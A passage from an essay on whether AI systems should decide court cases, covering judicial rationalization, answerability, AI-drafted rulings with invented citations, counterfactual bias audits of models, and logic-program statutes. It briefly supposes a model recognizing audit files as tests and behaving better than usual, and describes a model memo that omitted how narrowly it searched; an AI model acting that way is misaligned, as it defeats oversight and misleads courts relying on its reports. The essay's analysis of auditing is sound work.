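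All of these risks except living under the same law depend on what other people can see. If the judge admitted the appeal partly because she liked the tenant, no newspaper or disciplinary body is likely to find out. She has to publicly defend only the reason she gave, the hospital stay. She therefore answers for whether her stated reasons are good law, but seldom for whether they were her actual reasons.

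The threat of criticism can even make judges less candid. If Shull had tossed his coin in private and then cited respectable reasons, he would probably have been safe. Being answerable for their reasons gives judges a motive both to avoid improper grounds and to hide them. The war-crimes experiment can't show which effect is larger, because its judges were anonymous.

### Standing behind a decision

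Tasioulas argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that answerability is valuable in itself. He starts from a narrow idea of the rule of law, which requires laws to be public, clear and stable, and officials to follow the laws they have announced. He thinks these requirements are meant to respect people's capacity to weigh reasons and choose how to act. AI judges might follow the law more consistently than human judges and still fail to show that respect.

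One of his objections is that a justification that had no effect on the decision is a "fool's gold version" of the real thing. That objection also applies to a human judge's rationalization. But he argues that an AI judge would lack answerability even if its legal reasons had produced its decision. A human judge can commit herself to the law as a source of reasons, to deciding cases according to it, and to a particular ruling as what the law requires. He says an AI system can't take responsibility for keeping these commitments because it can't step back and consider whether to make them.

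A litigant who thinks a ruling is wrong may still value having a judge take responsibility for it. Tasioulas thinks this is partly why people want their day in court even when they expect to lose. He also cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more mistakes. This is weak evidence for his view, since the offenders may have hoped for mercy. Dhami herself would prefer an algorithm. Volokh regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results, which would make them unnecessary if machines got better results without them.

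A judge who was rationalizing can still answer for her decision, even if she doesn't know what caused it. If she admitted the appeal because she liked the tenant, she did not fully keep her commitment to decide according to the law. But she can still read her opinion the next morning, conclude that the hospital stay was good cause, and defend the ruling in good faith. Answerability is therefore a better reply to the parity argument than an appeal to judges' sincerity, because it doesn't require premise 1 to be false.

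So the losing party also gains less from a judge's answerability than it seems. A tenant who lost because of her abrasive manner might face a judge who sincerely defends the ruling on other grounds. She could blame the judge, but she would be no closer to knowing why she lost.

### Judges who could be in the dock

Answerability can also be mutual. Tasioulas borrows a contrast from Plato's *Laws* between a slave doctor, who prescribes by trial and error without explaining anything, and a free doctor, who explains the treatment and learns from the patient. A trial should resemble the free doctor's practice. The parties argue that they followed the law, the judge shows in her reasons that she considered their arguments, and all of them are answerable to the same law.

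Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), that judges should be people who could themselves be defendants. A judge who sentences a drunk driver could one day face the same charge, whether or not her written reasons are faithful, but a language model could not.

The possibility is greater for some laws than others. Almost any judge could be charged with drunk driving, but a judge who hears asylum claims is very unlikely to need asylum, and a judge who owns her home may never face a rent increase. Plato's image also fits a rationalizing judge badly, because the parties' arguments may have played no part in her decision.

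Tasioulas anticipates the objection that he compares machines with idealized judges, when real judges also rationalize. He replies that how far judges fall short is a matter for investigation, that a shared human nature helps people interpret one another, and that human judges could at least live up to the ideal. That possibility gives a litigant some reason to hope, but not much if the judge cannot discover what influenced her decision. He also accepts that in some types of case, gains in consistency and efficiency may outweigh these values.

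### Immunity from lawsuits

In practice, judges are well protected from the consequences of their decisions. A US federal judge serves for life unless Congress impeaches and removes her. Law clerks draft many opinions, and some orders are unsigned, so there is no individual to criticize for them. US judges also have absolute immunity from lawsuits for damages over their rulings, even if they made a mistake, acted maliciously or exceeded their authority.

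In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada applied this immunity in *Phillips v. Parlade*, a case Volokh reported on his blog at Reason. A litigant had sued a state judge, alleging that she relied wholly on AI to decide his case. He argued that a ruling made without any human thought was not a "judicial act", so immunity did not cover it.

Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit without deciding whether the allegation was true, because the judge being sued would have been immune either way. The immunity covers judicial acts. Whether an act is judicial depends on factors such as whether judges normally perform it, whether it took place in chambers, and whether the dispute is about a case before that judge. Issuing a ruling clearly qualifies.

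Judicial immunity depends on the kind of act, not the thinking behind it. A judge who agonized over a ruling for a month and one who pasted in a chatbot's answer have the same protection from damages. The litigant could still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint, as Volokh points out. But a defender of AI judges can fairly say that if answerability means paying damages for one's mistakes, human judges have very little of it.

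Judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings because a judge who feared being sued by every losing party might rule for whichever side was likelier to sue. Immunity keeps that irrelevant fear out of the decision but makes the judge less answerable for it, so accountability has to come mostly from reputation and discipline.

### Two judges explain their AI drafts

Two American cases from 2025 show how that works. On June 30, Judge Julien Neals's court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case. According to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley (2025), the defendants' lawyers complained that the opinion attributed to their clients statements they had never made, quoted passages that were not in the cited decisions, and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate's court in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that also contained errors.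 Both judges withdrew the documents, and Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, demanded explanations.

Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that staff had released an early draft by mistake. He called this "human error" and replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that it too had gone out before the usual review. He wrote, "It is my job to ensure the veracity of all cases cited," and now requires a second clerk to check every draft and attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

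No model could be answerable in this way. Two named people had to explain themselves to a senator, accept public embarrassment and change how their offices worked. However, neither letter mentions any penalty for the judge, and both describe action taken over the junior person's conduct. The letters also differ on an important point from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, which says that the judges approved the orders. The judges say that the drafts skipped the review that should have come first.

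The judges had to answer for errors that anyone with a legal database could find. Nobody asked whether the opinions gave the real grounds for the rulings. Wingate came closest to addressing this when he explained that he had called the mistakes "clerical" because they did not affect the core legal reasoning or the judgment. If so, he would have reached the same result without the inaccurate material, even if the order gave some of it as a reason for the ruling.

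Judges who are open about using AI may also attract criticism that more secretive colleagues escape. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* quotes a federal appeals court's remark from February 2026 about a Texas trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI as an aid in an election case. The appeals court wasn't sure whether this was the case under appeal, but warned that the public must not perceive "that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools". The court was right to care about public confidence, but a judge can avoid that perception either by using AI less or by keeping quiet about it, and only using it less would make the published reasons more his own.

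### When a signature is not enough

According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the federal courts' interim guidance advises against delegating decisions to AI, tells users to verify its output, and holds people, including judges, accountable for all work they do with its help. If accepting responsibility were enough for answerability, a judge could restore it by signing a model's draft.

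A judge of the Cour supérieure du Québec rejected a version of that idea in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). Like the tenant's case, it began with a missed deadline. A care home claimed about $1.2 million from a Montreal health authority, but sent its formal notice of the dispute almost three years after the authority had refused to pay, when the contract allowed 90 days. An arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties had chosen from a list of ten, dismissed the claim as late. In his own legal analysis, he relied on one article and four decisions that did not exist.

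Justice Martin Sheehan could not annul the arbitrator's award just because it was wrong in law. He also thought the outcome was legally acceptable, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. He still annulled the award, because he inferred from the invented legal sources that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI and had given up his role of reviewing the result. The parties were entitled to a decision by the person they had chosen.

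Sheehan gave two reasons why the author of a decision matters. The first, like Sedley's, was that writing out reasons can change the decision. The second, quoted from Re, was that an opinion has full authority only if the deciding court itself offers an adequate justification, even if a party or a commentator could have supplied one. On Re's argument, a perfect defence of the award by somebody else would not have repaired it.

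In the judgment, Sheehan accepted that decision-makers may use researchers and clerks if they remain responsible for the writing, and he said that minor use of AI might not invalidate an award. He also left open whether a court hearing an ordinary appeal would let a sound decision stand despite such a breach. The arbitrator was caught only because the citations were false, and he could have delegated just as much without anyone knowing if the model had found five real authorities.

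A judge who reads a model's draft carefully before signing is in a better position than this arbitrator, because she can check the citations and defend the argument. But suppose the draft recommends refusing the tenant's appeal and the judge signs because she finds it convincing, though she would have found a draft for the tenant just as convincing. The model's recommendation then decided the case, and unless the opinion mentions it, that influence is undisclosed. The judge is responsible for the ruling but can't explain it, because neither she nor the tenant can see what led the model to recommend refusal.

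### Rules on who may write the reasons

Quebec's courts adopted common guidelines on August 31, 2026 that are meant to keep judges' reasoning human. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advise judges not to use generative AI to analyse facts, assess credibility, determine outcomes or draft any part of the reasons for a decision. Judges may use it for limited tasks, such as preparing a chronology from facts they have already identified or a purely descriptive summary of a document. The guidelines state that generative AI "is not subject to any form of accountability", as translated in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

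The same guidelines make the judge entirely responsible for the reasoning and do not let her blame the tool for errors. If responsibility were all that mattered, the courts would have had less reason to advise against AI drafting. They seem to think a judge can properly answer only for reasons she has worked out herself, though they also worry about confidentiality and about instructions hidden in the parties' documents. An optional checklist suggests that judges form their own analysis before consulting a tool and keep a record of it. The record would at least show whether a judge had changed her mind after seeing the model's output.

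The text is presented as a set of recommendations, so it is less strict than a ban. It also raises the question of whether AI and clerks should be treated alike, because the judgment in the arbitration case allowed clerks to help with decisions. A clerk's draft can rationalize a judge's decision too, and in Liu's experiment, delegating the writing reinforced bias. A judge can ask her clerk why a paragraph is there and can dismiss a clerk who lies. The losing party can do neither and sees only the judge's name, whether a clerk or an AI drafted the reasons.

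A New York bill takes a narrower approach. Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reports that Senator Michelle Hinchey's bill, S.10741, would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly rely on fabricated legal authority. Despite the headline, using AI would not by itself be misconduct. The state's judicial conduct commission would consider how many authorities were fabricated, how the judge had verified them, and whether the errors affected the outcome.

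For that last factor, the commission would have to ask whether the judge would have ruled the same way without the invented case. A judge who wanted to avoid punishment would have good reason to say yes. The bill would probably discourage fake citations, which do harm, but it would not apply to an opinion that cites only genuine cases and leaves out what decided the matter.

### Why judges might use AI anyway

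The strongest argument for letting judges use AI is that courts are overwhelmed. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. A tenant who waits three years for a judge's personal attention may well prefer a prompt ruling that a judge has checked. Ehrlich writes in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (2026) that AI can already read the papers in a case and competently draft a ruling, and that overworked courts will probably find this irresistible.

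Bans may also lead judges to hide their AI use. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that several of its judges were already using AI tools on their own, without supervision, before the court set up an official pilot. A court can't question a judge about AI use it doesn't know about. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes judges and law professors who were dismayed by Neals's ban and thought courts would gain more by adopting the technology.

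A middle position is to vary the rule by type of document. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe accept AI support for drafting routine judicial documents, but call for stringent requirements when AI helps to apply the law to the facts. An order that moves a hearing from Tuesday to Thursday needs little personal deliberation, and the parties can easily see whether it is right. A contested ruling on good cause needs more deliberation and is harder to check, because the law may support either result.

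A judge who openly cites a model as neutral evidence is still responsible for her ruling. Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that judges who use language models to find the ordinary meaning of a legal term still make discretionary choices. A judge who asks a model what "good cause" means has chosen the model, the question and how much weight to give the answer. She should be ready to defend those choices along with the ruling.

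### Whether a court or a company could answer instead

If a model decided cases without a judge, people would still have designed it and chosen to deploy it. Tasioulas accepts that these people are answerable for it, but calls their answerability "distal". They answer to everyone the system affects for having adopted it, but they have not decided the tenant's case and may be as surprised by the ruling as she is.

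A court service could narrow that distance by naming an official to defend each ruling, much as Slosser and Olsen's benefits officer already defends her agency's refusals. The court service could also compensate people it had wronged and stop using a faulty model, which would correct thousands of future decisions at once, as disciplining one judge can't. But people in an institution can also protect one another from criticism. The Post Office had managers and lawyers who could have answered for Horizon's faulty data, and the prosecutions still went ahead.

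The developer is better placed to investigate what influenced a decision, because it can rerun the case and examine the model's internal activity, while a judge has only her memory. But the developer may not want to share what it finds. Sheehan noted that companies often refuse to discuss how their algorithms work because they regard them as trade secrets. A court could require disclosure in its contract and make the company pay for serious failures. Navarro's ruling protected a judge and did not consider whether a software supplier would be immune, so a company might have more to lose from a bad ruling than a judge does.

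Even a fully cooperative company should not defend the ruling in law. It has a commercial interest in showing that its product was right, and the public never gave it authority to decide what "good cause" means. The court would have to answer for the legal reasons, and the developer for what the model had responded to. A human judge has to answer for both alone, and can often defend the legal reasons but not identify what he or she was responding to.

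The court's official would also need the power to change the result. If she could only explain the refusal, the tenant could complain to her but could not get the decision corrected. If she could hear the tenant's arguments and reverse the model's decision, she would in effect be a judge reviewing an AI draft, and she would have to do more than sign it.

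## Can an AI's decisions be checked better than a judge's?

Critics of AI judges can accept that human judges rationalize and still argue that other people can detect it. Appeal courts, dissenting colleagues and researchers all examine judges' decisions, but they mostly check whether the stated reasons are good law. It is much harder to check whether those reasons actually led the judge to the decision, and a language model may be easier to examine for this than a person.

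### Appeals, dissents and statistics

An appeal court can correct a tribunal that misread "good cause" or found a fact without evidence, but it works from the record, which doesn't show that the members liked the tenant. A dissenting member is better placed, because she heard the same witnesses and sat through the deliberations, and she can tell the public that the majority has stretched the rule. But she may not know why her colleagues stretched it, or she may have liked the tenant too. A judge who sits alone has no colleague to dissent.

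Statistics can reveal influences that no single opinion would. If a court assigns late appeals at random, its judges' caseloads will be similar on average. Suppose Judge Adams refuses 50% of tenants with Polish names and 30% of tenants with English names, while Judge Brown refuses 35% and 30%. Weaker excuses among the tenants with Polish names wouldn't easily explain why Adams's gap is 20 points and Brown's is 5, because both judges would see them. If each judge had heard 200 tenants from each group, chance would be an unlikely explanation too.

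Even so, the figures don't show whether Adams is too harsh on Polish tenants or Brown too lenient. Adams may also be reacting to something that often goes with a Polish name, such as not having a lawyer. No tenant could learn from these figures whether her appeal would have succeeded under another name.

### Questioning the judge

American courts generally don't allow anyone to question a judge under oath about why she ruled as she did. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), about a Secretary of Agriculture who had fixed the rates that market agencies at stockyards could charge. The trial court had let the agencies question him about how he reached his conclusions, including how closely he had studied the record and how he had consulted his subordinates. The Supreme Court held that this was improper because his task resembled a judge's, and it thought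 that questioning a judge this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility".

The rule protects judges even against litigants who allege bias. In *Mitchell, Maxwell & Jackson, Inc. v State of New York* (Weinstein 2019), an appraisal company was suing the state over charges that its reports contained forged signatures. An administrative judge had upheld the charges, and a court later annulled his decision. The company wanted to ask him about his "true motivations, biases and prejudices" and why he had discounted certain witnesses. Weinstein refused to allow this, partly because the answers would not have been relevant to the company's claim. He recognized an exception for cases with evidence of impropriety, but the company had only emails about scheduling between the administrative judge and the prosecuting side. A litigant therefore needs evidence of an improper influence before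 she can ask about it, and a judge's private liking for someone seldom leaves such evidence.

Massachusetts's highest court went further in 2012, as *Privilege Precludes Asking* (Gertner, 2012) recounts. A district attorney had accused a judge of showing bias over a twenty-year career, and the disciplinary commission's investigator demanded the judge's notes and diaries and wanted to question him. The court held that a judge's "mental impressions and thought processes" are absolutely privileged, even in a disciplinary inquiry and even if the judge has written them down. According to the ABA Journal's *Mind Reading*, the court found no case that rejected such a privilege. Investigators can still ask about conduct, such as a private conversation with one side or a financial interest in the case.

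Gertner, a retired federal judge who signed a brief in the case, defends the rule by arguing that, much like judges' immunity from lawsuits, it keeps fear of the litigants from influencing rulings. That fear is a serious concern when the complainant is a district attorney, whose office takes part in every criminal case. But the rule undermines the claim that human reasons can be checked. Anyone can check whether a judge's stated reasons are legally sound, but the people with the most cause to doubt that those were the real reasons are not allowed to ask.

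Abolishing the rule might not help much, because a judge who had rationalized could sincerely repeat the rationalization under oath. Careful questioning might help the judge remember some of how the decision was made, as Petitmengin's interviewers helped people remember how they had chosen a face. Notes written before the judge settled on a result would probably be better evidence than testimony, but the Massachusetts privilege covers those too.

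These protections need not apply to a model that decides cases itself. It has no career at stake, so running a file through it a thousand times won't influence its next ruling. But when a judge consults a model, courts might treat her prompts as confidential, as Massachusetts already treats judges' discussions with their law clerks. If they did, nobody outside her office could find out how much the model had influenced her.

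### From hiring programs to language models

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decisions. They accept that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code. But investigators in a discrimination case have a narrower question to answer, such as whether an employer hires fewer women because of their sex or for some other reason. They can examine the data that went into the algorithm, change a feature of an applicant and see whether the decision changes. They can't do this with a manager, who may lie or may not know why he prefers men.

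Kleinberg and colleagues' argument covers *screening decisions*, in which someone picks people from a pool of candidates. One algorithm, the trainer, learns from past data and produces another, the screener, which scores each applicant. People choose what the trainer should predict (a salesperson's revenue, for example), which past cases it learns from and what information about each applicant the screener receives. Bias can enter through any of these choices. Investigators can examine each choice separately, provided the law makes companies keep the data and records. The researchers warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

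The most useful part of this argument also applies to language models, because a court can run the same file again with one fact changed, but much of the rest does not. A judge can ask whether revenue was a fair target for a hiring program to predict. But developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it in other ways, so a judge can learn little from its training objective about why it refuses late appeals. Its training data is also far too large for a litigant to search, even if the developer shared it.

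The experiment is also harder to do cleanly with court evidence. In a table of job applicants, sex may be a single column that an investigator can change. But a tenant's ethnicity may show in her name, her address, the wording of her witness statement and the letter from her priest, so changing only her name tests only the effect of the name.

A court service can act on a gap in outcomes between groups even if it can't explain the gap. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) points out that people can compare the outputs of competing algorithms without finding the input that causes the discrimination. The court service could run the same case files through several models and reject those with the largest gaps.

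### An audit of 1,000 late appeals

Suppose a court service runs each of 1,000 old files through its model twice, once with a Polish name for the tenant and once with an English name, changing nothing else. The numbers below are invented.

| | Admitted under Polish name | Refused under Polish name |
|---|---|---|
| **Admitted under English name** | 600 | 24 |
| **Refused under English name** | 6 | 370 |

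The model gives the same ruling under both names in 970 files. In the other 30, it refuses the appeal under the Polish name 24 times and under the English name 6 times. Overall, it refuses 39.4% of the appeals under Polish names and 37.6% under English names, a difference of 1.8 percentage points.

The *sign test* shows whether chance could easily explain this. It ignores the 970 files with matching rulings, because they contain no evidence that the model favours either name. If the name made no difference, and the model merely wavered on some files, each of the 30 mismatches would be equally likely to go against either tenant, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6, in either direction, is

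$$2 \times \frac{\binom{30}{24} + \binom{30}{25} + \dots + \binom{30}{30}}{2^{30}} \approx 0.0014,$$

or about one in 700. The court service should conclude that names influence its model. The size of the effect is less certain, since the data fit a true difference of anywhere from 0.7 to 2.9 points.

Researchers could not do this with a single judge because she would remember the first copy of each file. They would have to give her different files under the two names, and ordinary differences between the files would hide such a small effect. Measuring it as precisely as the audit did would take about 16,000 decisions under each name, or 32 years of work for a judge who decides a thousand appeals a year.

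The auditors can also read the opinions in the 30 mismatched pairs. In one pair, the stated reason for refusing the Polish tenant might be that she spent nine days at home before going into hospital, while the stated reason for admitting the English tenant might be the hospital stay. If none of the opinions mentions the tenant's name, the audit has found an undisclosed influence. The court service can also use the audit to estimate how often the name changes outcomes and how often opinions omit it, the two quantities in the common measure of unfaithfulness.

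### What the audit could miss

Some of the 30 mismatches may be noise, since a model can rule differently on an identical file. Noise doesn't favour either name, so it is very unlikely to produce a split as uneven as 24 to 6. It can, however, hide a real effect. If 300 pairs had differed, 159 against Polish tenants and 141 against English ones, the difference would still be 1.8 points, but chance alone would produce one that large about a third of the time. Noise also makes it hard to tell which tenants the name affected. To find out, the court service could run each of the 30 files another twenty times under each name. If the model refused a tenant 19 times under the Polish name and twice under the English one, her name mattered, whereas with 11 and 10 refusals the first mismatch was probably luck.

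An audit finds only the influences that someone thought to test. The court service could test more of them, such as the layout of the medical record or the order of the documents, but it would need a stricter standard of proof for each. If it independently tested twenty factors that had no influence, and accepted as proof any result with a one in twenty probability of arising by chance, it would have a 64% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Tightening the threshold to one in 400 for each factor would reduce that chance to about 5%, and the result for names would still meet the threshold.

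Changing names can also miss discrimination that doesn't depend on them. A model might treat Polish and English names identically but give less weight to translated medical letters, which Polish tenants submit more often. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (2026) that studies of discrimination usually overlook such unjustified gaps. They propose measuring whether similarly qualified people from different groups get different results, whether or not the decider considered group membership. This measure works for judges as well as models. In court, though, "similarly qualified" would mean having an equally good legal case, and lawyers may disagree about which tenants have one.

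Auditors also need the same version of the model that made the decision. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, warn that a result produced today may disappear after an update next month. A court could avoid this by running a model on its own computers. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing one for sentencing at a cost of more than $7 million, but Ho and Martin think such a project is probably beyond US courts. Running its own model would also limit a court to smaller open models, so it might have to give up the model that decides best to use one it can preserve.

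Some of a model's omissions can be found only in a record of its steps. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to assess whether a US agency had properly answered objections in 88,800 public comments on its repeal of some environmental rules. In 18 minutes the model produced a memo with quotations and precise citations, but its log showed that it had looked at only the top ten results of each search. It could have missed an objection that only one group had raised, and a judge who read only the memo would not have known. Changing names in the comments wouldn't have revealed this either. A judge seldom gets such a complete log from a human clerk.

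The audit also assumes that the model treats test files like real ones. A model might recognize a thousand pairs of appeals that differ only in a name as a test, and behave better than usual. Its supplier could also cheat. Ho and Martin recall that Uber identified police regulators and showed them a simulated version of its app, in which the cars never arrived. They want contracts to limit suppliers' ability to treat judges differently from other users. A court could also mix altered copies of old files into its daily caseload, with the two versions weeks apart. Judges in experiments also know that researchers are studying them, and nobody can secretly give a sitting judge a fake appeal without wasting a hearing on it.

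### Finding an influence does not justify a ruling

Suppose further runs confirm that the model rejected one tenant's appeal only because she had a Polish name. She wouldn't have learned this from its opinion, but she still doesn't know whether she should have won. Her excuse may have been good enough, or it may have been poor and the model would have wrongly accepted it from a tenant with an English name. Someone has to decide her case again and give legal reasons for the result.

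Not every influence is a fault. If the model refuses a tenant once the auditors delete the mention of her hospital stay, it is responding to a fact that the rule makes relevant. The experiment is the same as the one with names, so the auditors need to use the law to determine which result is a defect.

A clean audit would be even less informative for the losing party. A tenant who hears that names made no difference in 1,000 old files has little to put in her appeal. *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks) counts auditing a system's outcomes as a way of explaining the whole system, not a single decision. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) similarly treats information about how a model was tested as a general explanation, and reports that several legal commentators find specific explanations more useful for challenging a decision.

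### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that helps judges research and interpret facts or law as high-risk. Its Articles 12, 19 and 26 require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both suppliers and users must normally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended *Article 113* to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for AI used in the administration of justice.

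Such logs would help auditors only if they contained enough information to repeat the decision, including the case file, the instructions and the exact version of the model. Six months may also be too short a time to keep them, because many litigants wait longer for an appeal.

Suppliers of high-risk systems will also have to look for bias, and may need sensitive data to do so, such as litigants' ethnicity, which European privacy law normally protects. The amended Act lets other suppliers and users process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This would give a court a legal basis for using ethnicity data to check its model for bias against Polish tenants. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the provision does not require these other suppliers and users to look for bias.

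Article 86 gives people affected by a high-risk system's output a right to "meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that this right covers AI that assists a judge, whereas the right to an explanation under the EU's general data protection law covers only fully automated decisions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a litigant can use the right before then.

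It is also unclear how faithful the explanation has to be. Metikoš and van Domselaar treat this as an open question that depends partly on why litigants should be able to challenge AI. If the purpose is to find errors, a plausible but unfaithful explanation could defeat it by leading the tenant to look for the error in the wrong place.

### Dossiers and test environments

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes stronger duties for American government agencies, and courts could adapt them. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, documenting its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. In a court, a similar requirement could prevent a software update from quietly ending the practice of treating hospital stays as good cause.

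Caputo also proposes that reviewing courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their systems. This would make oversight cheaper, because one audit can cover thousands of decisions. But deference could do harm in an appeal from an AI judge. Even if the court service published its audit and argued that a gap of 1.8 points was tolerable, some tenants would still have lost because of their names. A good audit is a reason to trust a model's typical ruling, but it should not stop a tenant from asking for a rerun of her own file.

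Courts would also need somewhere to run these tests. NCSC's *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025) describes a secure service where American judges and court staff can already try generative AI. Ho and Martin propose a more ambitious platform, where the federal judiciary would put the same question to several leading models, inspect their sources and intermediate steps, and record which version gave which answer. Stanford runs a similar platform for nearly 40,000 people with one to two full-time engineers and some additional support, and spends tens of thousands of dollars a month on the models.

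Ho and Martin propose the platform as a way to learn about the technology before courts rely on it, but it could also run the audit of late appeals. They want suppliers to retain none of the judges' data, since an AI company with a case before a judge could otherwise learn from her prompts. But nobody could rerun a disputed decision without that data, so the court would have to keep the files and prompts itself and decide when a losing party may use them.

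## Can the stated reasons be the decision procedure itself?

Courts have to audit a language model because its opinion may leave out what produced the decision. A different kind of system could avoid this problem by writing down the same steps that produce its result. Its stated reasons would then be its actual grounds, and nobody would need the parity argument to excuse a gap between them. Designs differ in how much of a decision they can cover this way.

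### Statutes written as programs

The most direct approach is to turn the law itself into a program. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) did this with the 1981 Act that defines British citizenship, using Prolog, a language in which programs consist of facts and if-then rules. They thought much statute law consists of definitions, which suit logical rules. Their program was a proof of concept that covered parts of the Act, according to *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an entry in the COHUBICOL research project's survey of legal technology.

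Under one section of the British Nationality Act 1981, a person is a British citizen if she was born in the UK after the Act took effect and either parent was then a British citizen or settled there. When the Act's rules are written in Prolog, the program takes the facts about an applicant and searches for a chain of rules that ends in "she is a British citizen". That chain is both how the program reaches the conclusion and the argument for it, so the program can print it as the reasons.

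Prolog treats a statement it can't prove as false, so programmers have to be careful about missing facts. Nobody can prove who an abandoned baby's parents were, so a carelessly written program would deny the baby citizenship. The Act presumes that such a baby qualifies unless someone shows otherwise, and the programmer has to write that presumption in. Catala, a newer language designed for statutes, makes this easier by letting programmers put each piece of code beside the provision it implements and write general rules and exceptions separately.

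### A claim for a delayed flight

EU law on flight delays is precise enough to show how this works. A passenger who arrives at least three hours late can claim a fixed sum, unless the airline proves that the delay came from "extraordinary circumstances" that it couldn't have avoided even by taking all reasonable measures. The sum is €250, €400 or €600 depending on distance, according to The Brussels Times' *Deal on EU air passenger rights* (2026). A reform entered into force in October 2026, but most of it applies only from 23 October 2027, according to *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026) by SkyRefund, a company that handles such claims. The reform keeps the three-hour threshold and the range of amounts.

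For a flight within the EU, let $t$ be the delay on arrival in hours, $d$ the distance in kilometres, and $E$ the statement that the airline has proved its excuse. The compensation in euros is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < 3 \text{ or } E \text{ is true} \\ 250 & \text{if } t \ge 3,\ E \text{ is false and } d \le 1500 \\ 400 & \text{if } t \ge 3,\ E \text{ is false and } d > 1500. \end{cases}$$

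Suppose a passenger flies 2,000 kilometres within the EU and arrives three hours and forty minutes late, and the airline offers no excuse. The program's trace, the record of the steps it took, would look like this:

| Fact | Rule applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived 3 h 40 min late | Three hours or more | Claim can succeed |
| Airline offered no excuse | Airline must prove its excuse | Compensation is due |
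| 2,000 km within the EU | More than 1,500 km | €400 |

The passenger's name is not an input, so it can't have influenced the result, and nobody needs to compare a thousand pairs of files to confirm that. The passenger can also run the counterfactual tests herself. She would have got nothing if the delay had been two hours and fifty minutes, and €250 if the distance had been 1,400 kilometres. This all requires the program to print its actual trace, not a stock paragraph.

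Even a genuine trace can be incomplete. If the airline proves two good excuses, a storm and an air traffic control strike, a program that stops at the first one it finds will cite only one of them. The programmer can prevent this by making the program search for every sufficient ground.

A program can also give faithful reasons for a decision that is wrong in law. The text of the 2004 regulation grants this compensation for cancelled flights, and the Court of Justice of the EU did not extend it to long delays until *Sturgeon v Condor* (2009). A program that followed the text in 2005 would have refused every delayed passenger and accurately reported why. A programmer who codes a statute has to choose between possible readings, and the motives for that choice won't appear in any passenger's trace. But the programmer chooses once for everyone, without knowing who will claim, so sympathy for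 a particular passenger can't affect the choice. If the court publishes the code, lawyers can also challenge the reading before the program decides their clients' cases.

### Adding up points

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that are interpretable to begin with instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. Brożek and colleagues note that interpretability is arguably a stricter demand than explainability. But for many decisions, the law provides no formula.

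Suppose, for example, that a court uses a scoring model to decide whether to release defendants before trial, and holds anyone with five points or more.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Each missed hearing in the past two years | 2 |
| Charge involves violence | 2 |
| Under 25 | 1 |

A 22-year-old with two missed hearings and a non-violent charge scores 5, so the court detains her. At 30, she would have scored 4 and been released. The score sheet shows that her age made the difference, which a judge deciding without the sheet might not have admitted or even noticed.

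She may still object that her age is a bad reason to jail her. The point for being under 25 presumably reflects past records in which younger defendants missed more hearings, and other people's missed hearings are a weak reason to hold her. The sheet accurately states this doubtful reason, so at least she knows what to challenge. It's less informative about why the facts on it predict missed hearings. If people without cars miss more hearings, they will get worse scores, although the sheet never mentions cars.

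### A language model that supplies the facts

Scoring models and statutory programs need their facts in a fixed form, but court files consist of letters, statements and arguments. A mixed system has a language model convert the file into formal statements, and a *solver*, a program that derives conclusions from such statements, works out the result. For the delayed flight, the model might read the boarding pass and the airport's log and write "arrival delay: 220 minutes". If $T(x)$ is the list of statements that the model extracts from file $x$, and $S$ is the solver, then

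$$\text{outcome} = S(T(x)).$$

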